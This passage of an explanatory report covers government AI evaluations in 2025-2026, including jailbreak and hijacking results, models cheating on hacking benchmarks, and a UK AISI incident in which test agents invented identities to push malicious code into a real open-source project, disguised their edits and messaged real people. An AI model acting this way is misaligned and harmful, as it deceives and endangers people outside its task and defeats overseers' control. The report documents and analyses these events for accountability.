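| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
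| Combined rating | All five subjects | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the combined rating with a method that examiners use to compare students. It assigned each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and modeled the chance of solving the task as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. CAISI found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. On a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

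V4's rating was close to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put V4 eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

The estimate depends partly on CAISI's decision to weight the five subjects equally, however many benchmarks each contained. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and one of the science tests, but the three contests together counted no more than the single test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 trailed by 17 points. The weighting is reasonable, because every model scored at least 90% on the contests, so they could hardly separate the best ones. Still, the gap would be much smaller if the estimate were based mainly on mathematics and science.

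CAISI found that the Chinese model V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### What officials and reporters added

In NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", referred to DeepSeek's models as "adversary AI", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff were more careful, writing that including a model did not assert its "superiority over any other model" and that their measurements had known "methodological limitations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

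Lutnick's first claim fits the hacking results for GPT-5 but fits the other results less well, since V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the first table. His warning about foreign AI in general goes beyond the evidence, because DeepSeek was the only foreign company CAISI had tested.

NIST's own summary was also slanted in places. It listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, although CAISI had found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Ticong reported that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, V3.1 received about 25% more queries in its first four weeks than the American open-weight model did in its first month.

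Reporters then added their own errors. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the American models won every test, but NIST had written "almost every benchmark". MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more than a comparable American model. If the American model costs 35% less, DeepSeek costs about 54% more, so the mistake understated DeepSeek's relative cost.

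CAISI published the Kimi and V4 evaluations without a statement from Lutnick and in plainer language. Someone who read only the September press release and the May scores could easily think they came from different agencies.

### The choice of American models

The fiercest critic of the September report was Eric Hartford, who develops open AI models without the usual refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". He also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral. The report did include gpt-oss, an American open model, but Hartford had a point about the emphasis. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the first table, losing only on hacking. A headline comparing the two countries' open models would have favoured China, but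 NIST led by comparing DeepSeek with whichever American model did best.

CAISI's September cost finding also depended on which American model it compared with DeepSeek's. It picked GPT-5-mini, a cheap model of similar ability to V3.1. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, an independent set of tests cost $913 to run on GPT-5, $356 on Kimi K2 Thinking and $41 on DeepSeek V3.2-Exp. These figures don't contradict CAISI's, because they cover a more expensive American model and a newer DeepSeek model, released in the same week as CAISI's report. But they show that an equally accurate comparison of different models could have produced the opposite headline.

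CAISI explained its choice of American model more fully in the V4 report. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding expensive American models helps the American side in a cost comparison, so V4's win is more credible.

### Open weights against guarded services

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own machines. It could not do this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, which their makers offer only as online services. These services may include filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests before the model answers or stop its replies.

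CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a model from another Chinese company, states that for the security and safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on, as the public would encounter them, and added none to the Chinese models. CAISI did not test the services that DeepSeek and Z.ai run themselves, and warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

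If CAISI used the same arrangement in September 2025, filters may explain part of the gap between 94% and 8% on jailbreaks. The comparison would still be useful to a business choosing between running a DeepSeek model on its own servers and paying for an American service, since those are the options CAISI tested. But the gap is weaker evidence that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. Separate results for gpt-oss would help to settle whether they do, but NIST's summary gave only one figure for the American models. Hartford called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but offered no test results.

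The GLM-5.2 report also showed that a Chinese open-weight model could do well on CAISI's tests. The testers tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model refused most of the plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak. It resisted attacks tailored to it better than other open-weight models did, but less well than the American services. But it never refused to help develop working attacks on software when the testers did not state a malicious purpose.

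CAISI disclosed that it had measured the American models' skills with the filters off, so no product on sale has both the skills and the safeguards that CAISI reported for those models.

### Secret tests and published methods

Hartford also objected that nobody outside the government could reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. Keeping them private guards against memorised answers, as it did with UK AISI's private challenges in 2024. V4 did badly against Opus 4.6 on two benchmarks that CAISI or its partners had kept private, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. That could mean DeepSeek's scores on public tests were inflated, or that the private tests required skills in which V4 was weak. V4 also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secrecy alone can't explain its poor results. But CAISI ran only some of that benchmark's hacking challenges and estimated the rest, so that score is less certain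 than the others.

By May 2026 CAISI had given critics more to check, including the formula behind its ratings, its computing budgets and the software it used. It had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not keep only those on which DeepSeek did badly. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it had set up the model correctly. For GLM-5.2 it used a special prompt from the developer, without which the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

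CAISI also found American models cheating on its tests. In a research post, NIST reported three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's older o3 did. It found none for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked, so it was publishing a result that reflected badly on OpenAI and not on its Chinese competitors. The effect on scores was small. Even if each instance had gained GPT-5 a full challenge out of 40, cheating would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score, a small part of its lead over V3.1.

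### One country's propaganda

The test of Party narratives had political origins. *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (Pakistan Today, July 2025) described a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments were already scoring Chinese models on how closely they followed Beijing's positions. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks, so officials had a public message in mind before CAISI published anything.

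Independent researchers have found the same behaviour. In June 2025, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, also covered questions about human rights and ethnic minorities in other countries. When asked these questions, Kimi switched to the Party's messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

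Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models reflect Chinese censorship, but denied that this was a security flaw and complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. CAISI did ask the American models its questions about China, and their answers show that the Chinese models were different on that subject. It did not run an equivalent test for narratives preferred by the American government or by a company's owner. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had left out Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which others had found to generate misinformation. Uren (2025) criticised both models in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*.

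CAISI's finding about DeepSeek can therefore be accurate even if its choice of question is partisan. The test measures how much Chinese models repeat Beijing's views, but a buyer cannot use it to find the most politically neutral model. "Four times as many" also sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates, since V3.1 avoided the listed narratives in 95% of its English answers.

Censorship may also affect security more directly than Hartford allowed. Uren reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

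### The model and the service

People can use DeepSeek's models through the company's app, through another company's servers or on their own computers. The app sends their questions to China, but a downloaded model does not. Hartford invited readers to run one and check that it sent no data to anyone. Hartford accused NIST of deliberately conflating these uses by counting downloads while warning of national security risks.

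Hartford was right that the evaluation contained no evidence of hidden surveillance, and NIST's summary did not allege any. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) also found no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems, and agreed that running a model locally greatly reduces the risk to users' data. But keeping data away from DeepSeek does not prevent hijacking. If a company runs the model on its own servers and lets it read email, a criminal can still send a message telling it to forward passwords. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so its hijacking results apply to this situation. Hartford's experiment would not reveal the problem because it involved no tools or incoming messages.

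### Independent measures of the gap

Other evaluators' results matched some of CAISI's findings on capability. Meinhardt and colleagues cited two independent indices, each combining many benchmarks, that showed Chinese models catching up. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, 22 Chinese models ranked above the larger version of gpt-oss in December 2025. V3.1 and Kimi also usually beat gpt-oss in CAISI's tests.

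The evaluators differed more over Kimi K2 Thinking. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked it second in the world, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally*, while CAISI called it a modest improvement on V3.1. Even in CAISI's tests, Kimi was strong at science and mathematics and weak at hacking, so the choice of tests could explain much of the difference. In July 2026, CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, a smaller gap than it had found for V4.

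That month the British institute helped to evaluate another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most successful models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Britain has less reason than the US Commerce Department to promote American companies, so its involvement makes the result more credible, though the two institutes still share software.

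None of these checks deals with what CAISI chooses to publish. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the three model evaluations described here were all of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. Every later model assessment on NIST's news list for the centre, up to December 2026, is also of a Chinese model. In 2024, US AISI had published a report on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that described the weakness of its safeguards. In 2026, CAISI published detailed accounts of Chinese models' flaws but kept most of its work on American models private, so the public would get a one-sided picture even if every report were accurate.

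### Why security hawks valued the reports

Members of Congress who wanted to restrict Chinese AI welcomed the first report. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped it would win bipartisan support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik, who had defended Paul Christiano's qualifications in 2024 and now worked for the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, said the evaluation confirmed earlier warnings about Chinese models and compared their spread to "Huawei on steroids".

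In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in support of CAISI's work. He praised the centre for publishing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that researchers and businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026). Hartford had attacked the evaluation as meant to discourage people from using Chinese AI, and Budd valued it for much the same effect. Budd also went from flaws in downloadable models to the dangers of Chinese "platforms" in a single sentence, a confusion Hartford had complained about.

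## 2025 and 2026 in Britain: published results and an incident in the institute's own testing

While CAISI kept most of its work on American models private, UK AISI began to publish more of its own. In December 2025, the institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Over the next year it published tests that named several leading American models. It also had to explain how some of these models had targeted real people during one of its experiments.

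### From averages to named models

UK AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, using results from models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025. In a factsheet issued the same day, the government said the report should "cut through hype and misinformation".

According to the law firm CMS, the main findings included a rise in models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks from 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. Models also beat PhD-level scores on biology questions and were catching up in chemistry. But the institute combined its results from more than 30 models to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* described the models as unnamed.

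Averages were enough to support the main claim, that AI was improving quickly, but they did little to help hold a company to account. A trend line could hide the bad result of a developer with unusually weak safeguards, and outsiders could not compare the institute's score for a model with the developer's own.

The institute also estimated how fast the hacking tasks that models could finish alone were getting longer. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for task length at eight months, which means nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth. Two models released that spring "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. The institute repeatedly predicted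 slower progress than occurred, which counts against the suspicion that it is alarmist, since an alarmist forecaster would tend to err in the other direction.

UK AISI published results on named models alongside the averages. According to its list of publications, it reported in November 2025 on how three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, behaved in alignment tests. In 2026 it published hacking results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also compared open-weight models with closed ones, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests covering a wider range of subjects, CAISI had put GLM-5.2 about six months behind and V4 about eight. The British figures support CAISI's conclusion that the Chinese models trailed, although they suggest a slightly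 smaller gap for V4.

Companies can also publish outside testers' findings in the documents that accompany a model's launch, but they choose what to include, and OpenAI had left out the results for o1. On 28 September 2026 UK AISI published its own finding on GPT-6 Astra, reporting that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's announcement had praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries". Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts this praise with independent tests that showed the opposite. Like the 2024 finding on Sonnet's safeguards, the institute's finding on Astra counts against the idea that companies have captured it.

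### Who decides what the public sees

The government formally decides what UK AISI publishes. The institute is part of a government department, and the government described the trends report as its own publication. Ministers could therefore delay or block the publication of a result, although there is no public evidence that they have. They would sometimes have a good reason, since a detailed report on biological weapons could help an attacker.

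The companies receive many of the findings before the public does, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the joint tests of 2024. It is not clear from the public record whether a company can demand changes to a draft, or how long it has to read one. There are good reasons to show a developer a draft, since it may spot a mistake in how the testers set up its model, or need time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. But a developer could also get an embarrassing sentence removed without readers of the final report knowing.

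Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the same department that was courting AI companies, and it also made research arrangements with them itself. It agreed one with Google DeepMind a week before publishing the trends report and another with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs in February 2026. In May it agreed a third with Microsoft, covering tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A harsh report could damage these relationships too.

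The move to the Cabinet Office took the institute out of the department that had negotiated the government's deals, but brought it closer to the Prime Minister. It did not give the institute the legal basis that ministers had planned in January 2025. The inspection power ministers proposed in October 2026 covers access to companies' systems. To publish independently, the institute would need other provisions, such as a duty to release findings within a set time and a limit on what ministers or companies could remove.

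### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. It also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most important software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

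UK AISI had early access to Mythos and years of results to compare it with. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that the institute had been running the same hacking tests since 2023. The institute's job was to find out whether Mythos was much better than earlier models and where the danger lay, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

The institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with capture-the-flag challenges like those in the joint tests of 2024. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time. These challenges test skills separately, whereas a real attack on a company can require dozens of steps across many machines.

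To test Mythos on a longer attack, the institute used "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours to take over the whole network. Mythos was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

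Mythos's attempts varied widely around the average. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failures averaged only about 18 steps. In most attempts it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6, but it stood out because it sometimes got through the later stages. Ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

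The institute gave reasons why its test might overstate or understate Mythos's abilities. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and Mythos was not penalized for triggering alerts. The testers had also given it access to the network at the start. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but that they could not "say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones. But Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in each attempt, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

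Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes equipment that runs industrial machinery. The institute warned that this did not prove such equipment was safe, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching it.

### One result, several readings

People who thought Mythos was a serious danger could cite the first complete takeover, while those who thought the alarm excessive could point out that the test had no defenders. Tom Quinn took the second view on the technology site Digit, writing that the "jury is still out" on Anthropic's claims because the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* likewise found "a more nuanced picture than the hype might imply".

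A month later, new results gave the other side some support. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, given so few attempts, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

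By then sceptics had a different argument. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, and Epoch AI reported that people were citing its similar scores on a range of hacking benchmarks as a reason to calm down about Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos looked less exceptional if a competitor could launch a model of roughly equal skill within weeks. A pessimist could worry more, though, because two companies now had such a model. Whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos depended not only on the abilities the institute had tested, but also on how well real companies defend themselves and how much protection the safeguards would have given.

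No prominent sceptic or supporter appears to have said that the British test changed their mind about Mythos, but the test may still have narrowed the dispute. Quinn doubted the larger danger but accepted the institute's judgement that Mythos was a "step up" from earlier models. The sceptical coverage relied on the institute's caveats and did not accuse it of helping Anthropic with its publicity. People on both sides treated the measurements as honest and argued about what they meant.

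### The agents that went beyond their task

In late July 2026 UK AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total, and asked each agent to find a protected piece of data. The testers gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the companies' filters against hacking.

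On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent had gone outside the simulation and was trying to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, which volunteers maintain and anyone can use. They stopped all the tests within about an hour. The institute disclosed this on 4 August in its *Incident Report*.

The agent had researched the software's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people to try to get them to run harmful programs. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledged that some of the agents' actions had limited effects outside the test.

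Agents had acted outside their task in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models stayed within their task in all 44 of their runs. One agent had also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

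The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had previously seemed unnecessary. The institute had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. But it thought these mistakes did not fully explain the incident, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

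Parts of the institute's account were more flattering than its evidence. It described the episode as behaviour that it existed to uncover "in a controlled evaluation", but nobody was watching the test as it ran. General security monitoring caught the agents instead, three days after they became active on 25 July. The institute also stressed that no agent had broken out of its secure environment, which is true but only partly reassuring, since the testers had given the agents a way to reach the internet.

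UK AISI had also had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action, it reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but both involve a model finishing a task in a way the tester did not intend.

### Who was to blame, the models or the testers?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, treated the episode as another example of what he calls "genie behavior". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put more emphasis on the testers, writing "It happened again" and that this time the British institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. Dunton (2026), writing for civil servants in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, said that the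 two companies' models "went rogue".

On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that both UK AISI and Irregular, a private security firm, had recently reported cases of OpenAI's models going beyond their "intended testing boundaries", according to CyberScoop. Because another tester had the same problem, unusual carelessness at the British institute is less likely to be the whole cause. It also suggests that the institute was following a common practice that had become unsafe, which is a weak defence for a body that advises others on testing.

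On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations. The institute's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test inside a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

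This weakens the defence that the model mistook real people for characters in a game. Järviniemi and his colleagues advised evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

Anthropic confirmed the main facts in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), including the nine runs in which its model had affected real people and organisations. Both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference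 matters commercially to Anthropic, because the first explanation means that it has made progress on the problem and the second means that the problem may only be harder to see. The two coordinated publication but evidently had not agreed on a single account.

### Whether the disclosure helped

After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its testing. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. The institute described this work as a first phase.

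The institute did not run some of its most important tests for about two months during the pause, even though its purpose is to examine new models before the public gets them. To someone who mainly fears false reassurance, that gap may be worse than the incident.

Earlier critics had reason to ask whether the institute would ever publish something its sponsors would rather keep quiet. This report embarrassed ministers, Anthropic, OpenAI and, most of all, the institute itself. It gave the number of runs, named the models and listed the institute's own mistakes. But the institute may not have had much choice, since someone else might have revealed the incident anyway. The malicious code had appeared on a public website, a maintainer had rejected it, and the institute had to contact GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. The institute still deserves some credit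 for disclosing the incident quickly and in far more detail than an outsider could have learned from the rejected code.

The institute also said it intended to have METR, the non-profit whose tasks it had adapted for the 2024 tests, carry out an independent review. METR knows the field well enough to find technical mistakes, but people who already distrust AI safety researchers may want a reviewer from outside that community, such as an accident investigator or an auditor.

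Nobody has measured how the episode changed public trust, so the evidence about the institute's standing is indirect. OpenAI continued to cooperate. In November it let the institute test an unreleased model with the hacking safeguards off, which a company would be unlikely to do if it thought the testers could not contain the model. The disclosure probably gave people more reason to believe what the institute publishes, but the incident probably gave them less reason to assume that it can run dangerous tests safely. A security agency deciding whether to share secrets would care a great deal about whether the institute can run those tests safely.

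### The hardest network falls

The institute had promised in April to build harder simulations. It built "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The designers of earlier simulations had planted weaknesses for a model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, so an attacker had to discover a route that the designers did not know about.

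On 1 December 2026 the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute included as a control, failed every time.

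The table sets these results beside those from the institute's earlier simulations.

| Simulated network | Model | Results published in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial equipment) | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
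| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted weakness) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is much less likely to be luck than Mythos's three successes out of ten in April. A cautious calculation suggests that it would succeed at least 73% of the time under the same conditions. Its successful attacks took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

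Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." As with the doubling times, the institute had underestimated the models. This makes it harder to accuse the testers of designing an easy exercise to produce a frightening headline, though they did choose to test hacking rather than something else.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that the institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9 concluded that the result showed a big jump in capability, but didn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the mistake alone can't explain the difference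 between the models. The head start might still have turned some failures into successes, so a rerun without it would be useful.

The lack of defenders is a more basic limit. In April the institute had said its future simulations would include active monitoring and people or systems responding to an attack. Zero Energy followed many of the best practices for network security, but nobody was there to notice an intruder and shut it out during the 15 hours a typical attack took.

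UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical", a danger threshold in the company's safety rules. A model reaches this threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The British test bears mainly on the second criterion. It involved one simulated network, so it could not show that the models would succeed against many real ones.

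The institute's agreement with OpenAI is meaningful evidence, even though OpenAI supplied the models and wrote the definition. The institute had built its own test with outside help, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the test could distinguish one OpenAI model from another. A sceptic might suspect the institute of helping with a company's marketing, as some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos, but both facts count against that suspicion.

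Irregular, another tester, had reached a more cautious conclusion about the earlier of the two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or Irregular may have given the model less time or weaker tools. The setup error may also explain part of the difference. The institute expects to test other companies' frontier models, and their results on Zero Energy would help show whether OpenAI's models are unusually capable or the network was easier to break into than its designers believed.

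## 2026 in Washington: White House control and the halt to public model reports

While UK AISI was publishing results on named American models, CAISI lost two directors, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The Trump administration explained few of these decisions in public, so much of this account relies on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

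### Two directors in one month

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that Burns was removed after four days because of ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security".

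Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected someone else while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, without mentioning Anthropic. The new choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

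These accounts are compatible, since the department never said why it had changed its mind. But there is some disagreement about who made the decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July, the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy.)

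Burns would also have been responsible for testing a recent employer's models, an ordinary reason for hesitation that the department did not give publicly. But Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher whose appointment had caused controversy in 2024, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, so the administration was evidently not removing everyone who had worked for an AI company. That makes the quarrel with Anthropic a more likely explanation.

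### The agreements of May

On 5 May NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, raising the number of major American developers with CAISI agreements from two to five. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson calling the older partnerships "ongoing".

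The new agreements allowed testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies could take part, and they advised CAISI through a taskforce on AI and national security. NIST's announcement did not mention a duty to publish results. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, states that the 2024 agreements had not provided for public transparency either. As far as the public knows, nothing in the agreements would have prevented officials from keeping the results secret.

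Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. Courtney Rozen of Reuters found on 11 May that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's site. The page had described tests for cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and other national security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The department didn't explain the removal. It doesn't seem to have ended the testing, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that the tests were continuing.

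### Executive Order 14409

In early May, reporters heard that the White House was considering government clearance for new models. The order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. That section gave officials 60 days to create a classified method of measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to the most capable ones, which the order calls "covered frontier models". The table shows who is responsible for each step.

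| Step | Who acts | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Create the classified tests and set the threshold | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The White House chief of staff, the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and NIST's director |
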